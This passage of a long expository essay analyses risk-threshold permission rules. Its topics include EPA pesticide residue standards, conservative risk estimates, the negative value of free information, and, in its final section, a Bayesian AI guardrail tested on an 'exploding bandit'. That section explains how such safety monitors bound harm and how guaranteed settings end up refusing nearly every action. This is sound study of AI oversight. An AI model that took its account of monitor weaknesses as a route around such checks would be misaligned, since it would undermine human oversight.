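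In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and set a single standard for residues in raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". In its report on the bill, a U.S. House committee warned that EPA would otherwise have to revoke many limits for residues that posed only a negligible risk, affecting an estimated 100 crops. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that the act did not repeal the clause, which still covers other food additives.

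The one-in-a-million figure comes from the committee's report, not the statute. The committee expected EPA to continue treating a lifetime cancer risk of that size as negligible, "using conservative assumptions", a practice that GAO, the audit office of Congress, had described in 1994. The standard depends on both the number and those assumptions. If EPA kept the number but switched to average estimates, it would allow larger residues, but the committee expected any new interpretation to protect the public at least as well as the existing one.

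### When benefits can justify a higher risk

The ordinary test does not consider a pesticide's benefits, but the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* contains a narrow exception. It covers harms, such as most cancers, for which EPA cannot identify a safe dose but can calculate a lifetime risk. The residue must be safe in all other respects. The pesticide must also either protect consumers from a greater health risk than it poses or be necessary to avoid a significant disruption of the domestic food supply.

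Even then, the yearly risk may be at most ten times its normal limit, and the lifetime risk at most twice its normal limit. If the normal lifetime limit is one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, then 14 years at the highest yearly risk would use up the doubled lifetime allowance. EPA must review the case after five years. If nobody has shown by then that the conditions still hold, it has 180 days to change or revoke the residue limit. The separate safety test for infants and children still applies.

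The exception also covers only existing residue limits. EPA can leave one in effect or modify it, but cannot use the exception to create a new limit or extend an old one to more foods. This fits badly with the committee's own example of aflatoxin, a poison from mould on peanuts and corn. No pesticide could prevent it at the time, and the committee thought a future one could qualify for the exception. But a new pesticide would have no existing limit, so it would first have to pass the ordinary test. It would need the exception only if its estimated risk later rose.

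The cap on lifetime risk can also make refusal more dangerous than permission. Suppose mould on untreated peanuts gives the people who eat them a lifetime cancer risk of 20 in a million, and a fungicide already in use removes this risk but adds 3 in a million of its own. The exception allows at most 2 in a million, so EPA would have to refuse the fungicide's residues at the level that adds 3. If growers then stopped using the fungicide, there would be 17 more cancers per million people. A risk limit that rose with the benefit, as the plant manager's did under Gamma-maximin, could allow the fungicide.

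### How caution multiplies

A cancer risk estimate is the product of several uncertain factors, such as the amount of residue on a food, how much of that food people eat and the potency of the chemical. If three independent factors are each lognormal (the logarithm has a bell-shaped distribution), with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, the 95th percentile of each is e^1.645, or 5.2, times its median. Setting all three at their 95th percentiles gives a product 139 times the median product.

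Multiplying the three factors' 95th percentiles gives an estimate far above the 95th percentile of their product, because three independent factors are seldom all high at once. The natural logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √3, about 1.73. The analyst's estimate is 3 × 1.645 = 4.93 above the median on this scale, which is 2.85 standard deviations, or the 99.8th percentile. The true 95th percentile is only 17 times the median.

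| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Estimate as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 3.1 |
| 2 | 99th | 9.9 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 31 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 306 |

The result depends on the three factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, setting each at its 95th percentile would put the product at exactly its 95th percentile. A maximum over a credal set can be even more extreme than the product in the table. If the set allows every combination of values, the upper probability of harm uses the worst value of every factor at once, however rarely those values occur together.

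Nichols and Zeckhauser give a simpler case, in which setting each of five factors at twice its expected value makes the estimate 32 times too high. They also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that used two alternative assumptions for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

EPA has moderated some of its assumptions since then. In 1986 it converted animal doses by surface area, which made risk estimates from mouse data about 13 times higher than conversion by weight would. The newer 3/4-power rule makes them about 7 times higher for a 30 g mouse. The statute also lets EPA use measured residues and, if the data are reliable, the share of a crop that farmers actually treat. The 99.8th percentile therefore shows the result of setting every factor high and does not measure EPA's caution.

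### Why a cautious estimate can pick the worse pesticide

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that the estimates are too high by different factors, so regulators can't rely on them to tell which chemicals are worse, as they could if the factor were constant. Suppose chemical A is really twice as dangerous as B, but the estimate for A is twice the truth and the estimate for B is ten times the truth. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If A and B are competing pesticides, banning B leads farmers to use more of A.

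In their other example, both estimates are correct. Pesticide A has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Pesticide B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000, so its expected risk is 1 in 20,000. With a million people exposed, A would cause about 100 cancers a year and B an average of 50. (The article gives case numbers a tenth as large, but this does not affect the comparison.) A regulator who looked only at the worst case would choose A.

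The one-in-a-million rule can lead to the same mistake because it is applied to each pesticide as if the alternative were no pesticide. If pesticide A has a known lifetime cancer risk of 0.8 in a million, and pesticide B has a 5% chance of a risk of 8 in a million and otherwise none, the rule permits A and prohibits B. Farmers who would have used B use A instead, which doubles the expected number of cancers.

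A common reply is that people are risk averse. Nichols and Zeckhauser answer that risk aversion makes no difference to an individual, who either gets cancer or does not, and so should care only about the probability. Risk aversion could matter to a society that regards 1,000 cancers from one cause as more than ten times as bad as 100, but they doubt that a society should take that view.

Their argument is weaker on the source of the 5%. They concede that for some steps, such as the extrapolation from animals to people, nobody can judge objectively how likely each estimate is to be right, and they propose asking several experts for subjective probabilities. Credal sets are meant for situations in which people do not trust such numbers. But the example does not need an exact number, because B is safer than A as long as its chance of being harmful is below 10%. If every expert puts that chance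 between 1% and 9%, a credal set with one distribution for each expert gives B a lower upper probability of harm than A. The rule gives the wrong result only if the set also contains the theory that B is certainly harmful.

It is hard to tell whether cautious estimates have increased deaths overall, and Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves call this an open question. Their real-world example, EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol, turned out well. Critics feared that cutting lead would increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had extrapolated the benzene risk from workers whose exposures were more than 1,000 times higher than the public's, but had counted heart disease from lead only in white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, the estimates were up to 5,000 deaths a year that cutting lead might prevent, compared with fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations.

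Estimates of such low risks cannot be compared directly with the true risks. In a country of 340 million people, a lifetime risk of one in a million means about five cases a year. Soon after EPA decided in 1988 to revise its guidelines, Resources for the Future's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that every proposed re-evaluation of a chemical had lowered its estimated risk, usually by a factor of about ten. This suggests that the first estimates were too high, but a uniform tenfold error would not change how the chemicals rank. Viscusi (2024), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, still names conservative risk assessment as a feature of policies that can make market failures worse.

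A letter in reply, Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, objected that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had relied on best estimates, not upper bounds. If so, the case against OSHA's caution is weaker, but the ranking problem is worse, because OSHA's numbers and EPA's would not be comparable. EPA's 2005 guidelines partly address the objection by asking assessors to report central estimates alongside the bounds where possible, and they suggest that central estimates may be better for ranking chemicals.

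### Reasons to keep the high estimate

An average over the population can hide people at high risk. If 1% of people have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and everyone else has none, the average is one in a million. The statute therefore requires EPA to consider groups with unusual diets or sensitivities, especially infants and children. This is a good reason to estimate the risk of heavy consumers separately, but it doesn't justify exaggerating the chemical's potency for everyone, since EPA could combine a heavy consumer's diet with an average estimate of potency.

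Limited data strengthens the case for using the upper limit. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a tumour at that dose is still 5.8%. A study of this size can miss a risk tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million, so the absence of tumours alone is weak evidence that the risk meets that standard.

Using a high estimate also gives companies a reason to collect more data. A pesticide with an acceptable average estimate but little data fails under an upper limit, so its maker has to pay for more studies to get it approved. With 100 tumour-free rats instead of 50, the limit falls from 5.8% to 3.0%. If EPA used average estimates, the pesticide would already pass, and its maker would have nothing to gain from another study, which could only leave the permission in place or take it away. The National Research Council, whose advice EPA's guidelines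 quote, listed "maximizing incentives for research" among the aims of such default assumptions. Similarly, for harms that have a safe dose, the law adds a tenfold margin for children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe.

But caution can discourage research. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that EPA used the results from the most sensitive animals. A test on another species could then raise the estimate but never lower it, just as adding a model to a credal set can never lower the upper probability of harm. A company that expected this would test as few species as it could.

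### Practice in 2025 and 2026

EPA still applies the 1996 standard. A rule on residue limits, published in the Federal Register on 20 February 2026, cites the "reasonable certainty" of no harm to infants and children. In March 2026, the Center for Food Safety described one in a million as EPA's benchmark for cancer risk but argued that the agency permits much higher risks.

The Center's examples come from EPA documents. A proposed decision from 2021 put the cancer risk from the fungicide iprodione in food and drinking water at up to 1.2 in 10,000, which is 120 times the one-in-a-million benchmark. A 2020 draft on another fungicide, thiophanate-methyl, estimated a risk of up to 4.3 in 10,000 from drinking water. Neither document was a final decision, and the Center sometimes treats these cautious estimates as forecasts of actual cases. The documents still suggest that exceeding the benchmark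 does not automatically lead to refusal, whereas under a strict threshold rule it would.

The highest risk estimates are for workers, including 7 in 1,000 for landscapers who mix one form of iprodione and spray it from a backpack. The food standard covers only exposure outside work. Worker safety falls under the pesticide registration law, which has regulators weigh risks against economic and social benefits. The same chemical can therefore be judged on risk alone as a residue on food, but on both risks and benefits when workers are exposed to it, even though the highest iprodione estimate for workers is almost 60 times the highest for people exposed through food and water.

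The Center also objects to how EPA decides which pesticides need a cancer risk calculation. EPA calculates one only for pesticides it classifies as known or likely carcinogens, which are 73 of the 570 it has assessed since 1985. In May 2025 it approved isocycloseram as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The Center says the rats and mice tested received doses far too low to support that classification, and that EPA has classified a closely related compound as a likely carcinogen.

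Once EPA decides that a pesticide is unlikely to cause cancer, it does not compare any estimate of cancer risk with one in a million. In effect, it removes every model in which the pesticide causes cancer from the credal set. If the Center is right about the doses, a weak study helped isocycloseram gain approval, but it would have counted against approval if EPA had used an upper confidence limit.

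## A free test that withdraws permission

Under the threshold rule, even a free and accurate study can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. With a credal set, this can happen whatever the study finds. Anyone who wants permission therefore has a reason not to run the study, much like a pesticide maker that expects another study to raise its risk estimate.

### A survey of the channel

Suppose a ferry crossing earns its company 10, whether or not the ferry runs aground. There is only one probability distribution, and it gives a 0.04 probability of running aground. The tolerance is 0.05, so the ferry may sail. The coastguard then offers a free survey of the channel. With probability 0.103, the survey finds signs of a shoal and the probability of running aground rises to 0.30. Otherwise, the probability of running aground falls to 0.01.

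| Plan | Expected gain | Probability of running aground |
|---|---|---|
| Sail without a survey | 10 | 0.040 |
| Take the survey and sail only if the channel looks clear | 8.97 | 0.009 |
| Take the survey and sail whatever it shows | 10 | 0.040 |

If the rule applies after the survey, it rules out the last plan, because a 30% risk is far above the tolerance. The company therefore expects to lose 1.03 by accepting free information.

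A free test cannot lower the expected utility of someone who maximises expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) sets out the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this. Without the evidence, the decision maker must choose one action for all possible results, and so gets the highest average utility that any single action offers. With the evidence, the decision maker can choose the best action for each result, and the average of those highest utilities is at least as large. The proof assumes that the same actions remain available whatever the evidence shows. The threshold rule violates this assumption, because a bad result makes sailing impermissible.

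The loss of 1.03 also leaves out the survey's main benefit, which is to cut the probability of running aground by more than three quarters. If running aground reduces utility by L, the survey changes expected utility by 0.031L − 1.03, which is positive when L is above 33.3. The survey raises expected utility from 6.00 to 8.07 when L is 100, but lowers it from 9.20 to 8.79 when L is 20. The cap causes the loss at L = 20, because a company free to maximise expected utility would sail even after a shoal warning, with an expected utility of 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4.

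The incentive to take the survey changes abruptly at the tolerance. If the initial probability is exactly 0.05 and the survey can still move it to either 0.30 or 0.01, the company expects to lose 1.38 by taking the survey. If the initial probability is slightly above 0.05, the ferry cannot sail without a survey, and the company expects to gain about 8.62 by taking one.

### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers have known about this problem since Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information has a negative value under a chance constraint. Blau compared the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which comes from an imperfect test, with the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In ordinary decision theory, EVPI is at least as high as EVSI, and neither is negative. Blau's example had

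0 > EVSI > EVPI

so that perfect information was worse than partial information, and both were worse than none.

The same ordering can arise for the ferry company. Suppose a perfect survey would reveal for certain whether the ferry will run aground. The company would cancel 4% of crossings, so its expected gain would be 9.6 and EVPI would be −0.4. Suppose a cruder survey catches a quarter of the dangerous crossings and never gives a false alarm. The company would then cancel 1% of crossings, so its expected gain would be 9.9 and EVSI would be −0.1. The company's expected gain is higher with the crude survey, even though that survey leaves a 3% risk of grounding and the perfect one leaves none.

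Charnes and Cooper, the founders of chance-constrained programming, replied the following year in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They distinguished the negative values from the reversed order, and complained that Blau had hinted at wider philosophical objections without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson later criticized the method as a whole in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and finding little evidence that people applied it with enough care. *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* argued that the simple example behind this verdict was wrong.

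Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, tried to value information in a Bayesian way. The planner knows the form of the distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan added a utility function, and information then no longer had negative value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that this changed the chance-constrained problem into a different one, and so did not resolve Blau's example. Jagannathan replied with a counterexample to a result about the utility function on which, according to the reply, LaValle's claim depended. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, in the same issue of *Management Science*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard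 it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The ferry example supports LaValle's main point. "Sail whatever the survey shows" and "sail only if the channel looks clear" differ only in what the company does after a shoal warning. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the first plan must also prefer to sail after a warning. Under the threshold rule, the company would rather not have the survey, but must stay in port if the survey gives a warning. No fixed values for a crossing and a grounding can produce both choices.

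### A limit on the plan or on each result

The dilemma disappears if the constraint applies to the whole plan before the survey, and not again after each result. The plan to sail whatever the survey shows has a total risk of 0.04, so it passes. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* gives the general condition for Gamma-maximin: free information can have a negative value only if the decision maker has no policy that ignores it.

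The drawback is that the ferry may sail after a shoal warning. Sailing when the channel looks clear uses 0.009 of the total allowance of 0.05, leaving 0.041 for the 10.3% of cases with a warning. The risk in those cases could therefore be as high as about 0.40. With the perfect survey, the company could even send the ferry out when disaster is certain, because this would happen on only 4% of crossings.

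A limit on the whole plan can also tempt the company to change the plan halfway. Before the survey, the company plans to sail whatever it shows. If the survey gives a warning and the company recalculates with a tolerance of 0.05, it has to stay in port. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) calls a strategy time consistent if, loosely, the planner never has to question it later. Adding a constraint on the probability of a final outcome destroys this property for strategies that depend only on the usual description of the system, such as the water level behind a dam. The paper restores consistency by adding the remaining allowance to that description. In the ferry's case, the captain would have to keep track of the figure of 0.40 as well as the survey result.

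*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) restores consistency another way, by letting each decision depend on the probability distribution of the system's state as well as on the state itself, but it describes the resulting equation as intractable in practice. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a "risk-to-go" that works similarly to the remaining allowance, and tests it on a well-known counterexample by Haviv.

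*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) explains why that counterexample is troubling. The planner must keep the expected frequency of visits to certain states to at most 0.125. By the time the system reaches state y, the plan has used 0.075 of that limit, leaving 0.05. Haviv thought the planner should obviously choose a different action at y, but that action would break the original limit, so he blamed the form of the constraint. The paper also quotes Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios the planner already knows cannot happen.

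The ferry's allowance of 0.40 violates Shapiro's principle. The allowance is so large only because the channel would probably have looked clear, and the captain now knows it didn't. *On Bellman's principle* gives a similar example, in which the limit becomes unreasonably loose in a state the system is unlikely to reach.

### A lamp that may be wired backwards

With a single distribution, a free test can withdraw permission after some results but never after all of them. The probabilities of harm after the various results must average to the probability before the test, so they cannot all be higher. The upper probability over a credal set can be higher after every result, so the test can withdraw permission every time.

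Suppose that, instead of a survey, the channel has a warning lamp connected to a perfect sensor. If the wiring is correct, the lamp lights when the ferry would run aground. If the wiring is reversed, it lights when the ferry would be safe. A lit lamp therefore means that two statements, "the ferry will run aground" and "the wiring is correct", are both true or both false. The probability of running aground is still 0.04 and is independent of the wiring, but the company knows only that the probability b of correct wiring lies between 0.4 and 0.6. By Bayes' rule,

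P(aground | lit) = 0.04b / (0.04b + 0.96(1 − b))

and the formula for a dark lamp swaps b and 1 − b.

| Probability of correct wiring | Probability of running aground if the lamp is lit | If the lamp is dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 | 0.059 | 0.027 |

Before anyone looks at the lamp, every distribution assigns harm a probability of 0.04, so the rule permits the ferry to sail. Afterwards, the upper probability is 0.059 whether the lamp is lit or dark, so the rule forbids the crossing. The company can predict this before looking, so it would cover the lamp if it could.

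Statisticians call this dilation. Whatever the evidence shows, the new range of probabilities contains the old one and is wider. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision and point out that it conflicts with Good's result about free information. Their 1993 work characterised the credal sets prone to it.

Dilation requires that a lit lamp raise the probability of harm under some distributions and a dark lamp raise it under others. If a lit lamp raised it under every distribution, a dark lamp would lower it under every distribution, and the upper probability would fall when the lamp was dark. In the example, the upper probability comes from b = 0.6 when the lamp is lit and from b = 0.4 when it is dark, although no single distribution makes harm more likely after both results.

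Both the survey and the lamp lead the company to cancel crossings, but the lamp's cancellations prevent far fewer groundings per unit of expected gain given up. With the survey, the company gives up 1.03 units and cuts the probability of running aground by 0.031, which is about 33 units for each grounding prevented. With the lamp, it gives up all 10 units to remove a probability of 0.04, which is 250 units for each grounding prevented. The lamp does worse because it leads the company to cancel every crossing, while the survey picks out the dangerous ones.

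### Paying to stay ignorant

Dilation also causes trouble for Gamma-maximin. In Bradley and Steele's example, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten to each, in unknown proportions. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the coin toss, the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet's expected value is 1. Once the player learns which urn was selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The expected value could then be as low as −1, so a player who follows Gamma-maximin will refuse the bet. Foreseeing this, the player would pay any amount below 1 not to be told which urn it is.

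The ferry company would do the same. If running aground cost 200, the crossing would be worth 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2 before anyone looked at the lamp. After either result, the crossing's lower expected utility would be −1.76, so the company would stay in port. It would therefore pay up to 2 to keep the lamp covered.

This is a case of the sequential objection that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has raised against Gamma-maximin. Bradley and Steele, drawing on a 1988 paper of Seidenfeld's, give a general version for any rule that ranks all options but violates independence, the axiom about mixing gambles. Suppose a person prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery between A and C. If they learn early that the lottery has not produced C, they will choose A. But beforehand they would rather commit to B, so they will pay to choose before learning anything.

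As Arzac argued for investors, a fixed cap also conflicts with independence. The ferry survey is an example, where A is staying in port after a shoal warning, B is sailing after one, and C is sailing when the channel looks clear. The threshold rule can therefore make a decision maker averse to information for two separate reasons. The lamp's effect requires a credal set, so a decision maker with a single distribution could avoid it. The survey's effect comes from the cap and occurs even when the company knows every probability exactly.

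Bradley and Steele defend imprecise probabilities against the charge that they make people pay to avoid learning. They grant that any plausible rule for credal sets will sometimes permit such payments, but argue that a good rule should never require them. Maximality meets this standard. After each possible result, the favourite action of each member of the committee of distributions is acceptable. By Good's theorem, a plan made up of one member's favourites is at least as good, by that member's probabilities, as not learning. Learning is therefore not certain to turn out worse according to any member, so it always remains acceptable. The same holds for E-admissibility.

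The defence is correct but sets a low standard. In the urn example, maximality permits the player to pay up to 1.5 to avoid the information, although the bet is worth only 1. One committee member believes all the black marbles are in the first urn. For this member, learning could have an expected value as low as −0.5, if the committee bet on the second urn and refused to bet on the first. Paying 1.4 to avoid the information and then betting yields −0.4, so it is not clearly worse than learning.

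The defence is also little help to a safety inspector. It works because maximality keeps both sailing and staying in port on the list after the lamp has widened the range. An inspector who applied maximality would let the ferry sail whenever sailing looked acceptable under at least one distribution. The plant manager's full run stayed on the list in the same way, at a 40% chance of injury.

### Remedies for a permission rule

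The inspector should apply the tolerance after seeing the survey result. Passengers about to board a ferry with a 30% chance of running aground are no safer because most surveys find a clear channel. The drawback is that companies will avoid surveys, and the threshold rule alone does not stop them, because it permits the crossing at 0.04 without one. An inspector who wants the lower risk of 0.009 therefore has to make the survey compulsory.

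Committing to a policy in advance works better in the lamp case. Before anyone looks, the company and the inspector can agree that the ferry will sail whether the lamp is lit or dark. That policy has an upper probability of harm of 0.04. But the commitment has to hold afterwards, and a captain who sees that the lamp is lit may find it hard to defend.

The less the company knows about the wiring, the greater the risk it might accept on a single crossing by committing to ignore the lamp. If b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that risk is at most 0.059. If b could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, a lit lamp could mean a risk of 0.44, and the company would be ignoring what may be a very good alarm. A limit on the whole plan's risk does not distinguish these cases, because that risk is 0.04 under every distribution in both.

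Judging plans as wholes also has a practical drawback. The inspector has to know every result that might arrive and what the company would do after each one, and someone has to keep track of the remaining allowance. The threshold rule then loses one of its main conveniences, that an inspector can approve a single action without knowing about anything else.

A compromise is to limit the risk of the whole plan to 0.05 and the risk after any result to something looser, such as 0.10. The ferry could then sail past the lamp when b is between 0.4 and 0.6, but not after a shoal warning or past a lamp that might mean a risk of 0.44. The inspector would have to defend a second number, and passengers could face a known risk of up to 10% on some crossings. Companies would still have a reason to avoid any survey that might push the risk above the looser limit.

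If the ferry can wait, the best response to the lamp may be to learn more about it. If an electrician narrowed b to between 0.45 and 0.55, the upper probability would fall to 0.048 and the ferry could sail under the original rule. If the electrician settled the question completely, the lamp would be as informative as a perfect survey.

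## The exploding bandit: an AI guardrail that trusts its most worried plausible theory

In most of the earlier cases, somebody chose the credal set by judgement. The plant manager had a range for p, CNES had a range of factors for its tracking errors, and EPA can drop every model in which a pesticide causes cancer. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose uses data to choose the set. It starts with a long list of theories, updates each one's probability by Bayes' rule, and blocks an action if any theory that remains plausible gives that action too high a probability of harm. They published the idea in 2024 and revised it in 2025 for UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI.

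Here, a theory is a complete probability distribution over what the system may observe, including the results of its own actions. It also gives a probability of harm for each possible action. A theory's prior is its probability before any data arrive, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Unlike the committee's theories described earlier, real theories do not all fit the data equally well, so the guardrail needs a rule for when a theory's posterior is low enough to ignore.

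### Two bounds on the true probability of harm

The true theory's posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and no two theories on the list are identical. For each action, the guardrail multiplies every theory's posterior by its harm estimate and adopts the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the adopted estimate can't be lower than the true theory's, because a theory with a lower posterior can have a larger product only if its harm estimate is higher.

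The theorem guarantees that this point will come but doesn't specify when. Suppose a machine's true failure rate is 1% of days and the only rival theory is that the rate is 2%. On average, it takes about 960 days of data to raise the odds in favour of the true theory twentyfold.

An agent's observations are not independent, since what it does affects what it sees next, and the true theory's posterior may then never approach 1. It is still unlikely to fall very far. Let w be the true theory's current posterior, p*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability of z over all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is w·p*(z)/m(z). If the true theory generates z, the average of the reciprocal is

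Σ p*(z) · m(z) / (w · p*(z)) = Σ m(z) / w ≤ 1/w

where the sums run over every z that the true theory considers possible. So the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning a stake into 20 times as much. Therefore

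Pr( the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior ) ≤ δ

and this covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

The guardrail uses this result to define its plausible set. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. Therefore, if α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least the true probability of harm, for every action at every step. The plausible set is the credal set of the threshold rule, and its highest harm estimate is the upper probability of harm.

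The allowance δ adds to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and a δ of 5%, the chance that the guardrail permits a given action and the action then does harm could be as high as 6%, mostly because the true theory may have dropped out of the set. To keep that maximum close to the tolerance, a developer needs a much smaller δ, and therefore a much smaller α.

### Four theories

Suppose there are four theories and α is 0.1.

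| Posterior | Combined posterior so far | α × combined posterior | In the plausible set? | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Yes | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.085 | Yes | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.100 | No | 0.9 |

The highest harm estimate in the plausible set is 0.3. The average over all four theories, weighted by their posteriors, is 0.076. At a tolerance of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the action, while one that uses the average permits it.

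The verdict depends heavily on α. If α is 0.2, the third theory also drops out of the plausible set and the highest estimate falls to 0.002. That is far below the average, which still includes the two theories that the set leaves out. If α is 0.05 or less, the fourth theory enters the set and the highest estimate rises to 0.9. The largest-product rule for independent data also gives 0.9, because 0.05 × 0.9 is the largest of the four products.

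If the four theories had equal priors of 0.25, an α of 0.1 would require a δ above 0.4, so the guarantee would hold with a probability of only about 60%. A δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.0125. The set then includes all four theories, and the guardrail blocks the action at any tolerance below 0.9.

If the posteriors are right, about 7.6% of actions like this one do harm, and a rule that uses the average is right to permit it. The reason to use the plausible set instead is that the posteriors depend on priors somebody had to choose, so nobody can be sure of them. If the fourth theory's prior had been twice as large relative to the others, the average would have been 0.115, and the averaging rule would have blocked the action too. A single probability of harm can also be low only because the evidence is poor, as the satellite operators found.

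### Ten arms and a reward limit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of several slot-machine arms to pull without knowing their average rewards. Their version has ten arms, each with ten visible features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden vector also contains ten 0s and 1s, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its features and the hidden vector have a 1. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The program draws new features and a new hidden vector at random for every episode. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden vectors is a separate theory, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally likely.

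The agent learns about several arms from one pull because the arms share features. It prefers arms with a higher expected reward but doesn't always take the best one. If one arm's expected reward is one unit higher than another's, the agent is about 1.65 times as likely to choose it.

Each episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a fixed limit and the bandit explodes. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. A pull has a 1.7% chance of causing an explosion if the arm's average reward is 2, 13% if it is 3 and 45% if it is 4. In the 2024 version, Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the best arm's actual average in each episode, so each pull of that arm had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

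The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One is a benchmark that uses the true probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. The other three use the posterior average, the largest-product rule and the plausible set. Each guardrail forbids every arm whose probability of exploding, as that guardrail calculates it, exceeds the tolerance. If it forbids all ten arms, the episode ends.

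| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | Almost none at low tolerances, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low tolerances, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely refuses | Higher up to a point, but starts to fall at a tolerance of 0.1 because episodes end early |
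| Plausible set, middling α | Closer to the posterior average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Closer to the posterior average, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at higher tolerances | Low, because it refuses almost everything |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

Even the benchmark allows many explosions at a tolerance of 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each would together carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion.

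### Why the guaranteed setting refuses almost everything

Each vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee at δ = 0.05 needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the first pull, all 1,024 posteriors are equal, so every vector is in the plausible set, including the one in which all ten features add reward. Under that vector, an arm's average reward is its number of 1s. At a tolerance of 0.1, the guardrail therefore permits only arms with two 1s or fewer. In 57% of episodes no such arm exists, and the episode ends before the agent has pulled anything.

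The posterior average permits arms with up to four 1s, and at the same tolerance it ends fewer than 1% of episodes at the first pull. At a tolerance of 0.01, the guaranteed setting ends 90% of episodes at the first pull and the average ends 57%. The largest-product rule behaves the same as the guaranteed setting on the first pull, because when all the posteriors are equal, the theory with the highest harm estimate has the largest product.

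With a moderate α such as 0.1, the plausible set starts with only ten of the 1,024 vectors, chosen by how the program breaks ties, so there is about a 1% chance that it includes the true vector. This guardrail may perform as well as the average, but the theorem would not be the reason, since it gives no guarantee in this experiment once α exceeds about 0.001. Only settings without a guarantee earn more than a negligible reward.

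Other guardrails can also guarantee safety by refusing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies guardrails that check an AI agent's use of tools, and shows that a common way of calibrating them can produce a valid safety certificate by blocking everything. A certificate therefore means little without the rate of false refusals.

The experiment also favours the posterior average, because the program drew the hidden vector from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The average was therefore exactly the right probability given what the agent had seen. The main reason for preferring the plausible set is that priors may be wrong, so a fairer test would draw the vectors from one distribution and give the agent another as its prior.

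In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with nothing blocked and no episode ending in an explosion. For large α, the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true probability much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true probability of 0.5, that estimate was usually too low. The good overall result came from the safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. Ray cautions that blocking some actions changes what an agent proposes next, so runs without blocking may not show how a guardrail performs in use.

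### If the true theory is not on the list

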